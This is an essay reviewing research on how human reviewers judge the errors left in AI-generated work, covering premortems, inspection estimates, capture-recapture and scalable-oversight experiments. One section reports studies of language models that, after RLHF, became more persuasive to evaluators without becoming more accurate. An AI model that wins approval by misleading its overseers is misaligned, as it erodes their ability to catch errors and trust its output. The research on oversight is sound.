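The largest set of experiments, reported in *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022), consisted of three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or said how many anagrams they would solve. They then gave at least two reasons for an imagined failure (a premortem), an imagined success or an unspecified outcome, or did no exercise at all. The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but it also led people to blame more of the outcome on things outside their control, such as weather and bad luck. People who did a premortem were no more likely than the others to do anything to improve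 their results.

The example prompt states that the fault was already in the code because a reviewer who blames a checkout fault on a change at the payment company has no file to inspect. For downstream harms, however, the reviewer may need to consider outside causes, so the prompt would need different wording. Reviewers may also be less defensive than Gandhi and colleagues' participants, who were explaining their own failures.

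### Does lower confidence mean better estimates?

Premortems could lower confidence without giving people any insight into the plan. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people tend to consider a hypothetical event more likely after explaining how it came about, an effect called explanation bias. The prompt about the checkout change might raise the reviewer's estimate of how likely a fault is simply because they have spent five minutes picturing one.

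Suppose a reviewer gives each of 40 changes a 10% chance of having a fault, and 10 of them are faulty. If premortems raise every estimate to 25%, the estimates become perfectly calibrated but are no more useful for finding faults than Ana's were. If premortems raise the estimates to 15% for the sound changes and 55% for the faulty ones, the average is still 25%, but a manager can pick out every faulty change. If only 2 of the 40 changes had been faulty, raising every estimate from 10% to 25% would have made calibration worse.

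The experiments on confidence don't distinguish between these cases. The flu and password plans had no known success rate to compare with students' confidence. Gandhi and colleagues used sporting events that did have results, and they describe the premortem as a remedy for overconfidence, but their findings are about how confident people felt, not how well that confidence matched the results. So the usual claim that premortems cure overconfidence goes beyond the evidence. Reviewers of AI output may well need more doubt, since the programmers studied by Kaufman and colleagues were as confident when wrong as when right, but it would help them most to doubt the particular judgments that are wrong.

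### Finding real problems

*How to Catch a Black Swan* (Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, 2016) came closest to testing whether premortems reveal real problems. As Collins describes the experiment, 101 experienced program managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to give a torpedo a new fuse, so that it would explode near its target rather than only on contact. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks and suggest changes, either by brainstorming or by doing a premortem. The scenario came from a real project whose planners had missed some serious risks.

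A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. Premortem teams produced more risks that scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. They were also better at naming the risks that the original planners had missed, which is much stronger evidence than a longer list. However, the 101 participants formed only about 20 teams, all working on the same case. A team that lists more risks also has more chances to include the right one, so it would be useful to know how many of the others were false alarms. In code review, for example, a list of 30 imaginary faults and one real one takes a lot of work to check.

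*Premortem light* describes a performance test in which teams used a short premortem on half of a series of challenges and their usual way of evaluating plans on the other half. With the premortem, they made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made fewer errors, without taking longer overall. However, the teams were avoiding their own errors, which is a different skill from finding someone else's.

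EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. It concluded that premortems were very good at bringing out risks. The review wasn't a controlled experiment, so other explanations are possible, such as the teams becoming more experienced.

Identifying a correct reason for failure helps little if nobody acts on it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams that did premortems early in a year-long project. On average, each team listed 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons concerned games that were too complex, such as those with too many levels, but few teams scaled back their designs. A review form could encourage action simply by having the reviewer choose one imagined cause, check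 it, and record what they found before giving the estimate.

### From project plans to AI outputs

No known experiment has had human reviewers do premortems on AI outputs. Klein believes that premortems in project meetings weaken people's attachment to their own projects and make it safe to voice doubts. A contractor who reviews an AI-written patch has no attachment to it and perhaps no colleagues to offend, so these benefits may be smaller. But a reviewer with a finished patch can often check an imagined cause of failure within minutes, while a project team can only speculate about a plan.

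Candor could still matter when a company's own staff assess its AI system. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) reports on a pilot workshop where groups of experts imagined how people could misuse a proposed system and then worked on ways to prevent it. The organizers observed that groups discussed problems more openly when they knew from the start that they would get a chance to fix them. This was only one workshop, but a company can easily tell reviewers how it will use their list.

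Recent work on AI risk assessment has mostly tested exercises other than the premortem. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops with 54 people to test whether AI assistance improved the sessions. Participants used a diagram of successive consequences, a template for imagining a stakeholder's experience, or a blank canvas. AI assistance improved the quality of the assessments for a chatbot companion, but not for a system that allocates kidneys. *InvThink* (2025) does use a premortem, but the language model performs it on itself, listing possible harms and ways to avoid them before it answers.

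The closest evidence on code review comes from AI reviewers. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, then had a second copy of each model estimate the chance that each patch was correct. With a standard prompt, the estimates were far too high. For example, GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but 35% of its patches were correct. A second prompt told the reviewing model to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before estimating. Like a premortem, this prompt directs the reviewer to look for faults, but it isn't a premortem because it doesn't state that the patch failed.

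Kaddour and colleagues measured how far the second prompt lowered the estimates for correct and incorrect patches separately, which shows whether the added doubt was informative:

| Model | Drop for correct patches | Drop for incorrect patches | Discrimination, standard prompt | Discrimination, bug-finding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
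| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

GPT became more doubtful about correct and incorrect patches alike. Its calibration improved, but a statistical correction to its original estimates improved it far more. Gemini and Claude lost more confidence in incorrect patches than in correct ones, as they should if a premortem is useful, but neither difference was statistically significant. The second prompt more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. All three models are about a year old, and people might respond differently.

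In one case, a patch was supposed to make a library catalog return a new identifier for books. The standard reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further, noticed that another function would leave the identifier out of the results, and gave it a 25% chance. The patch failed. The bug-finding reviewer found the fault by reading more code, not by imagining a failure, so a premortem that doesn't lead to more checking may achieve much less.

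Premortem prompts have done little to improve AI forecasts. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on four language models, using 100 questions about events in late 2024. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Scores were typically about 0.21, and the premortem prompt improved on a plain question by 0.008, which wasn't a significant difference. The models had no files to inspect, so the prompt couldn't lead to new evidence.

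Reviewers can also use a premortem to imagine opposite outcomes. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) uses one prompt in which a model imagines that the consensus forecast was badly wrong, first too high and then too low. The reviewer of the checkout change could similarly explain why the fault appeared, then why 90 days passed without one. This may offset the explanation bias, since people are less swayed by one imagined outcome when they also explain an alternative.

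Reviewers might also benefit from doing the premortem before they read the AI's work. All three of Kaddour and colleagues' models were slightly better at telling successes from failures when they had seen only the task description and the existing code than after they had seen the patch (discrimination was 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, for example). The differences were again not significant, but Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch distracts from the difficulty of the task. One model first gave a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on a setting whose exact name was hard to know. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed. A human reviewer who had written "wrong setting name" before seeing the patch would have had a reason to look the name up.

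## Can reviewers tell how many errors they missed?

Software inspection is a direct way to test whether reviewers can judge what they overlooked. Inspectors read code or a specification closely and log its faults. Researchers can plant faults in the material, ask the inspectors afterwards how much they think they found, and compare the answers with the actual number.

### Thirty developers at Bosch

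El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich ran this test with 30 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany (*The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, 1999). Three groups of ten each inspected a different module of C code from the company's own systems. The module's author or another very experienced developer had planted faults of the kind that testing usually uncovers and a compiler can't detect. Each participant worked alone with a one-page checklist, logged the faults they found, and then estimated what percentage of the module's faults they had found.

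The percentage implies a number of missed faults. If a developer has found 15 faults and believes that this is 75% of them, the implied total is

15 / 0.75 = 20

which leaves 5. The same calculation works for a team. If a colleague has found 2 faults that the first developer missed, 3 are left.

El Emam and colleagues compared each implied total with the true one. The median relative error was zero, so the developers as a group did not lean towards too many faults or too few. The quartiles were −0.25 and +0.21, so half of the implied totals were between 25% too low and 21% too high. One developer, who normally wrote software for a different platform, had found a much larger share of the faults than they thought, so their implied total was far too high. Accuracy was not significantly related to experience with C or with the type of product.

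A median of zero describes the group and doesn't make any one estimate reliable. Suppose a module has 10 faults and a developer has found 6 of them:

| Claimed share found | Implied total | Error in the total | Implied number missed | Actual number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.5 | −25% | 1.5 | 4 |
| 60% | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 12 | +20% | 6 | 4 |

The top and bottom rows are close to the quartiles, so about half of the developers were at least this far off. The errors are also larger in practice than they look, because the 6 faults already found are known and the whole error falls on the remainder. Here, an estimated total that is 25% too low makes the estimated number of missed faults 63% too low.

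The three modules had 10, 8 and 11 faults. Guessing 10 every time would have been off by 0, +25% and −9%, about as good as the developers' estimates. The developers had no way of knowing that 10 was a good guess, so their estimates suggest some sense of how thorough they had been. But the experiment can't show whether they would have distinguished a module with 5 faults from one with 30, and a manager deciding what to recheck needs estimates that can do that.

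The true totals were slightly uncertain too. The researchers added real faults that developers reported but nobody had planted, but they never counted faults in the original code that all ten readers missed.

### The decision to inspect again

El Emam and colleagues wanted to know whether these estimates could help a company decide when to reinspect a document for faults that the first inspection missed. The company could set a limit on the estimated number of faults left per line. Suppose an estimated 5 faults remain in each of two documents, one with 600 lines and one with 50. The first has about 0.008 faults per line and the second has 0.1, so with a limit of 0.01, only the second needs another inspection. The company could also require an inspection to find a minimum share of the faults. In published studies, code and design inspections found 57% of the faults on average.

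Most companies rarely reinspect anything, so the researchers used "never reinspect" as the comparison. Decisions that followed the developers' estimates were far better than never reinspecting when the limits were strict, but only about as good when the limits were lenient, because most modules would have passed anyway.

This shows that a company that never reinspects would probably gain by asking its inspectors for an estimate, but not that the estimates pick out the modules that need more work well. Suppose a company wants inspectors to find 90% of the faults, and only 1 inspection in 30 achieves this. Never reinspecting would then be the right decision once in 30 times, and reinspecting everything would be right 29 times. Estimates that lead to the right decision 24 times are much better than the first policy but worse than the second. A fairer test would also compare the estimates with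 reinspecting everything and with methods that don't rely on anyone's opinion.

The estimates would also be easy to distort. A team that is behind schedule could claim to have found 95% of the faults so that its document passes. El Emam and colleagues suggest holding inspectors accountable for their estimates, but the evidence they cite comes from forecasts of project costs.

### Do other studies agree?

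Earlier work had given reason to expect good estimates. In a 1985 doctoral thesis that El Emam and colleagues quote, Selby compared the share of faults that people thought they had found with the share they had actually found. The correlation was 0.57 overall and 0.79 for people who had read the code instead of testing it, so people who thought they had found a larger share tended to be right. But a correlation doesn't measure whether estimates are too high or too low, and this one would have been the same if everyone had overestimated their share by 20 percentage points.

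Basili and Selby (1987), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, reported the same pattern among 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students. Code readers estimated their own success most accurately, and functional testers, who check a program's behavior against its specification, least accurately. This is probably because readers know which passages they struggled with, while testers see only the results of the tests they thought of running. If so, a reviewer who has read all nine files of the checkout change should judge what they missed more accurately than one who relied on passing tests.

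Later studies disagree about whether stated estimates are better than calculated ones. *Using inspection data for defect estimation* (Biffl, 2000) proposed combining individual inspectors' estimates into a team estimate. *Investigating the accuracy of defect estimation models for individuals and teams* (Biffl, Halling and Köszegi, 2003) tested this at a university with 177 inspectors in 30 teams, who all inspected a software requirements document. The team estimates were more accurate and less variable than individual ones, and also outperformed one of the best formulas for estimating faults from inspection data.

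But Thelin (2004), in *Team-based fault content estimation in the software inspection process*, got the opposite result with 82 reviewers at two universities, where the formulas did better both for single figures and for ranges. Reading technique may explain some of the conflict, since Biffl and colleagues found that it considerably affected the accuracy of inspectors' estimates. A company can't assume that the median of zero at Bosch would hold for its own reviewers.

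### Counting missed faults from two observation records

The rival formulas mostly come from biology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch are marked, the first batch was probably about half of the population. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for estimating the number of faults in a document if two inspectors search it independently.

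Suppose the first inspector finds n₁ faults, the second finds n₂, and m faults are on both lists. The second inspector has then found m of the first inspector's n₁ faults. If those are typical of all N faults in the document, the second inspector has found the same share of the total:

m / n₁ = n₂ / N

Rearranging gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimator:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If one inspector finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 are common to both, the estimated total is N = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so an estimated 4 remain unseen. Their individual miss rates give the same answer. If there are 20 faults, the first inspector missed 40% and the second missed 50%, so together they would miss 40% × 50% = 20%, which is 4 faults.

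Neither inspector has to state an estimate. The method uses their two observation records, which must be specific enough to show when both describe the same fault. The inspectors must finish their lists before they talk to each other, because a shared hint increases the overlap and makes the document seem to have fewer faults than it does.

When the numbers are small, the result depends heavily on coincidence. If the two lists had shared 5 faults instead of 6, the estimate would have been 7 unseen faults. If they had shared 7, it would have been about 2. With no faults in common, the formula requires division by zero. Chapman's version avoids this:

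N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

It gives 19.4 in the example and always produces an answer.

A company with only one reviewer can use planted faults in place of the first inspector's list. If the reviewer finds 8 of 10 planted faults and 12 real ones, the estimated number of real faults is 12 / 0.8 = 15. Mills proposed this for software testing in 1972. Critics replied that planted faults are much easier to find than real ones, which would make the reviewer seem more thorough than they are and the estimate too low.

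### Small teams and difficult faults

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2000) tested these models on eight requirements documents that NASA software professionals had inspected. Each document had 15 to 29 known faults and six to eight inspectors, so the researchers could group the same inspection records into many small teams and see how the estimates changed with team size.

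The Lincoln-Petersen approach had a median error of about −45% with two inspectors and −34% with three. For a document with 20 faults, that means estimates of about 11 and 13. None of the six formulas they tested was accurate and stable enough with fewer than four inspectors. For teams of four or more experienced people, they recommend the jackknife formula, which accounts for some faults being harder to find than others.

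*Defect content estimation for two reviewers*, by Wohlin, Petersson and colleagues (2001), also reports that reliable estimates are difficult or impossible to get with few reviewers. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) reviewed the first decade of this research in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* and found that most evaluations favored the jackknife but that the field still needed experience from practical use.

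If the estimates are usually 45% too low, multiplying them by 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8, would correct the typical estimate. Briand and colleagues tried corrections of this kind, which improved the median error but roughly tripled the variance of the estimates with two inspectors. The correction also made good estimates worse. For example, a correct estimate of 20 faults would become 36.

The estimates tend to be too low because faults differ in difficulty. Imagine a document with 10 easy faults, each of which an inspector has an 80% chance of finding, and 10 hard ones with a 10% chance. On average, each inspector finds 8 easy faults and 1 hard one. Their lists share 6.4 easy faults (80% × 80% of 10) and 0.1 hard ones, for an overlap of 6.5. The estimate is therefore about

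9 × 9 / 6.5 = 12.5

although there are 20 faults. The inspectors have seen 11.5 different faults on average, so the formula suggests that 1 is left when the real number is 8.5. The two lists agree mostly because both inspectors found the easy faults, and the formula treats this agreement as a sign that they found nearly everything.

El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, measured this effect in a simulation with 30 faults and 1,000 inspections for each set of conditions. In the three sets below, each inspector had a 45% chance of finding an easy fault and a 5% chance of finding a hard one:

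| Hard faults among the 30 | Median error of Chapman's formula |
|---|---|
| 0 | −3% |
| 10 | −33% |
| 20 | −57% |

El Emam and Laitenberger still recommend Chapman's formula for two inspectors, because it usually led to better decisions than never reinspecting. Never reinspecting is as easy to beat here as it was at Bosch. With 10 hard faults and a requirement to find at least 57% of the total, the formula led to the right decision in 22% of the simulated inspections, compared with 12% for never reinspecting. Always reinspecting would have been right in 88%. They acknowledge that the decisions were often less than 70% accurate and that there is much room for improvement.

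Faults in places where nobody looks are an extreme case of faults that are hard to find. If two reviewers of the checkout change read the same three files, their lists can at best indicate how many faults remain in those three. If they read different files instead, their lists hardly overlap, and the formula produces a very high total even if both reviewers were thorough.

### Errors that every AI system missed

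In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers by changing or deleting text, then gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and all of them missed the other seven.

The 7 errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the information about preregistration (a public plan filed before a study begins) and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers reported only the results they liked. A careful reviewer might have asked about the missing information.

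The ranking of the systems is less certain than the pattern. Another AI model judged whether each comment matched a planted error, and a person only spot-checked its judgments. Several of the systems now have newer versions. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and GPT-5.5 made 512 comments in the run where it caught 71 errors.

For estimates that rely on overlap, the 7 errors that every system missed are more important than the 93 that at least one caught. Litvak lists results for eleven systems and settings. If every error had been equally easy to catch and the eleven had worked independently, then based on their individual scores, all eleven would have missed only about one error in 6,500. They all missed 7 in 100. Adding more systems of the same kind might never reveal such errors, because each one may have almost no chance of catching them.

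Running one system repeatedly would be even more misleading. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times and found that the repeats caught no additional errors. Suppose a journal ran the best system twice and got the same 71 errors each time. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate would be

71 × 71 / 71 = 71

and the journal would conclude that the system had missed nothing, although 29 errors remained.

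Litvak considers a different correction that uses the miss rate for each type of error. If the systems catch 10% of one type, multiplying the number caught by ten estimates the total. This fails for a type that no system catches, because multiplying zero still gives zero. Litvak knew about the 7 omissions only because he had planted them. Nobody knows how common such errors are in ordinary papers.

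### When a stated estimate adds something

Asking reviewers directly is most clearly useful when an inspection finds nothing. If a reviewer finds no faults and believes they have found 75% of them, the implied total is 0 / 0.75 = 0. Chapman's formula also gives zero when two reviewers' lists are both empty. The reviewer of the checkout change had read three files and seen no fault, but still estimated a 25% chance that one would reach users. Neither calculation could have produced that estimate. The second field should therefore ask for the chance or number of missed faults, not the share found, as was done at Bosch.

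A reviewer may also know about a weakness in the search that the list of faults doesn't show, such as having skimmed the refund code at the end of a long day or not understanding how the payment company handles duplicates. Some of this belongs in the observation record. Once the reviewer has recorded that six files are unread, a manager can allow for them without asking anyone. The reviewer's estimate then adds only an opinion of how risky those files are, which is worth having if the reviewer knows the system well.

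With two or three reviewers, a company can combine their stated estimates with the overlap in what they found. El Emam and Laitenberger suggest using Bayesian statistics, which adjusts a prior belief in light of new data. Suppose, for simplicity, that the document in which the two inspectors found 12 and 10 faults, with 6 in common, has either 20 faults or 30. If all faults are equally easy to find, the chance of exactly 6 shared faults is 35% with 20 faults and 9% with 30. The overlap therefore favors 20 by almost four to one. But if the inspectors' own estimates had made 30 three times as likely as 20 beforehand, the combined result would be 55% for 20 and 45% for 30. Including the estimates is useful when some faults are hard to find, because the overlap alone would then make the company too confident.

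Reviewers' estimates add less when four or more people have searched independently, or when reviewers give nearly the same answer every time. If everyone claims to have found about 60% of the faults, the company could estimate the total without asking them, by dividing the number found by the average share found in its past reviews.

Errors like Litvak's omissions are harder for either method to catch. A reviewer who doesn't know that papers should contain a statement about unreported measures won't list its absence or suspect that anything is missing. But an editor who has read Litvak's results knows what the AI systems have missed before. That editor could reasonably give a high estimate for missing disclosures even when every system has returned a clean report, and then check that part of the paper by hand.

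## What do experiments on overseeing AI show about reviewers' doubts?

Software inspectors can usually understand the code they review, but people who supervise an advanced AI system may not be able to check its work fully, because it knows more than they do or produces more than they can read. Researchers on scalable oversight look for ways to supervise such systems anyway. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which a weaker but trusted judge, such as a person, evaluates a stronger system's output well enough for the feedback to improve that system.

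The volume of AI output is already a practical problem for reviewers. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) let groups of AI agents do open-ended research for several weeks, and they estimate that a full review of the results would take months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they can only estimate whether the rest contains any. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

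No known experiment on overseeing AI has asked reviewers to estimate hidden errors separately from what they observed. The closest experiments recorded how much reviewers agreed with an AI's judgment, or how confident they were that an output was right.

### Experts and a fallible AI judge

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, built an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, from 1 to 5. In the first round, they worked without the AI. In the second round, they saw its score and reasons for each quality, and recorded on a separate 1–5 scale how much they agreed. They could then change their own score.

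The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points from the original. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores. After discarding unclear cases, the researchers compared the remaining 26 seeded errors with 80 untouched AI scores that a researcher had judged to be within a point of the correct score.

| | Seeded errors | Correct AI scores |
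|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with the AI (1–5) | 2.73 | 3.85 |
| Share of agreement ratings that were 1 or 2 | 44% | 10% |
| Share of experts' own scores that they changed | 21% | 17% |

If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as an alarm, the experts caught 44% of the seeded errors with a false-alarm rate of 10%. The AUC, the pairwise measure of discrimination, was 0.77. The experts caught larger errors more often, 55% of those four points off compared with 29% of those two points off.

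The experts changed their own scores almost as often when the AI was right as when it was wrong. The 12 experts each had 26 seeded errors to catch, which gave them 312 chances to object. They recorded disagreement about 137 times but changed their own score only about 66 times, and 17% of those changes were towards the false score. A changed score was therefore a poor guide to whether the AI had made a mistake, while the agreement rating was a fairly good one. This is the best available evidence from AI oversight that a separate field can hold information that a revised verdict leaves out.

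### Why the experts may have kept their scores

Another possible explanation is that the scores already showed the experts' doubts. Suppose an expert gave a video 4 for pacing in the first round, then saw a false AI score of 1. The expert should disagree with the AI and keep the 4, and the three-point gap between the scores would still show the doubt. Dong and colleagues don't compare the agreement ratings with that gap. If the gap identifies the seeded errors as well as the ratings do, the agreement field added no information beyond the two scores.

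Some experts may also have kept their scores because revising was optional and took effort. Others may have had enough doubt to mark a 2 but not enough to revise their scores. A second field would help most with these experts, but the experiment can't show how many there were.

The agreement rating also differs from a latent judgment because an expert who disagreed was comparing the AI's score with something they had seen. The experts had watched the videos, and the researchers kept only seeded errors that a viewer could verify from the video. The reviewer of the checkout change, by contrast, has to estimate what is in six unread files.

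One video did contain something closer to a hidden error. Its narration put DNA replication in the wrong stage of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct in the first round. One expert commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it, but the score didn't show this doubt. The AI system did flag the mistake.

The alarms would also be less useful where errors are rarer. About a quarter of the AI scores in the comparison were wrong. If only 50 out of 1,000 were wrong, the same rates would produce 22 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so fewer than one in five would be correct. The alarms might still be a good way to choose what to recheck. The researchers left the AI's own larger mistakes out of this comparison, so the rates apply only to errors that people had planted.

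### Confident approval of wrong outputs

In an older experiment, reviewers estimated how likely an output was to be correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared language models before and after RLHF. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. Both groups chose from 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval.

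| Task | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of the models' outputs more often, but the models hardly became more accurate. The theory of deceptive inflation describes this pattern. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, but its faulty programs often passed every test they wrote. In those cases, a student who honestly recorded what they observed would have written "all my tests pass."

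After RLHF, evaluators were 100% confident in more of the wrong answers about passages. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly in ratings of 75%, perhaps because the student evaluators knew that the problems were hard. A rating of 75% indicates some doubt, which the researchers lose when they convert the rating to "approved".

The evaluators also had a financial reason to hide their doubts. For programs, a correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, while a wrong one earned $1 and $2 respectively. A student who thought a program had a 60% chance of being correct could expect

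0.6 × $9 + 0.4 × $1 = $5.80

for writing 100%, but only

0.6 × $4 + 0.4 × $2 = $3.20

for writing 75%. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage answers of 50%, and they warn readers not to treat the numbers as true probabilities. Some students wrote 75% even though it paid less, which suggests that their doubt was real, but the experiment can't establish how well calibrated they were.

Later work has weakened the conclusion about RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had shortened the passages so much that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the passages at all. The model couldn't learn to answer correctly under these conditions, so training may have taught it to be persuasive instead. When Chandna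 and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the three setups and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

They did not repeat the human part of the experiment and consider the general risk plausible. The original results are therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. The results are better evidence about reviewers, who approved many persuasive but wrong outputs with high confidence, regardless of how the models came to produce them.

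### Estimates based on how an answer reads

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants read a question and an AI's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The material included professional-level exam questions, and most participants had no expertise in the subjects and no way to check the answers. UC Irvine (2025) announced the journal version in January 2025, but the models tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are now several generations old.

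The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. People were less well calibrated than the model and worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They generally overestimated its accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

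Part of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. People used to more accurate chatbots might reasonably have expected higher scores. But that wouldn't explain the effect of length. A reviewer's estimate of the chance of a hidden problem in the checkout change could fall from 25% to 15% just because the agent had written a longer summary.

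In a second experiment, the researchers had the models word their explanations to convey low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's calibration and discrimination both improved. A company could show reviewers the model's confidence, but their estimates would then partly repeat the model's, so the company should also collect an estimate before showing it.

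### Debate and deference

Debate is a well-known proposal for scalable oversight in which two copies of an AI model argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), which Recchia and colleagues (2025) summarize in an extended version of their paper. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate.

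Those accuracy results don't show how much doubt the judges had. A judge who accepts a false argument but reports only 55% confidence still gives a useful warning, unlike one who reports 95%. The results also don't show whether debate is better than open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend. Open consultancy is much harder to beat when the AI is usually right. As of their 2026 paper, Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which human judges had done better with another method than with open consultancy from a leading model.

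A preliminary experiment tested a simple form of debate. In it, 192 people answered hard two-choice questions after chatting with an AI model, and half first read AI-written arguments for both answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time, people who only chatted with it 69%, and people who also read the arguments 73%. The arguments improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong, so they may have prompted some justified doubt, but not enough for people to beat the model overall.

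An influential earlier study by Bowman and colleagues (2022) had looked more promising. It found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people sent fewer messages on average when they ended up with the right answer (4.5) than with the wrong one (5.6), and did best when they sent none. This suggests a simple strategy of answering from memory when possible and otherwise trusting the model.

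That strategy can raise accuracy without anyone noticing a single AI error. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the model gets 70% right on any set of them. Trusting the model on the other 60 gives

40 + 0.7 × 60 = 82

correct answers, more than the model's 70. Once the model also knows the 40, the advantage disappears. The transcripts don't prove that people worked this way, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern was also absent in a reading task where people had too little time to read the whole story.

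Deferring to the model would also make reviewers' estimates nearly useless for finding errors. A reviewer who always trusts a model that is right 75% of the time could write "25% chance of an error" on every form, as Ana did.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers up to 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants gave a probability for each answer before seeing GPT-4's response, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also received six questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

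The guidance didn't help. People who received it answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for the others, and GPT-4 had been right on 75%. Experts thought only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer when GPT-4 was wrong.

On average, people also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and that they could have given it 100%.

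Finding nothing is some evidence that an answer is right, but how much depends on the search. Suppose the answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong answer only one time in five. Someone who finds nothing should then raise their confidence to

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 79%

If research exposed four out of five wrong answers, the figure would be 94%. So a reviewer can reasonably become more confident in an answer that later proves wrong.

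But average confidence in the wrong answers shouldn't rise. In the first case, research exposes one wrong answer in five, so confidence in that answer drops to zero, while confidence in the other four rises to 79%. The average should therefore fall from 75% to about 63%. In the experiment it rose, which supports the researchers' diagnosis of confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes.

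The participants moved less far towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so their estimates still contained some information about whether it was right. A form could bring out more of this information by asking reviewers who find no error what they looked at and how likely their search was to expose an error if there was one. Nobody has tested whether this would reduce the bias.

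### Checking what an agent did

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking a computer-use agent, which operates a web browser for a user. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology company and were somewhat familiar with agents.

In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which happened in six attempts. This kind of error is a small part of a long log of actions, but it changes the result. Only three of the six people overseeing those attempts noticed it, and none of them arrived at the right answer.

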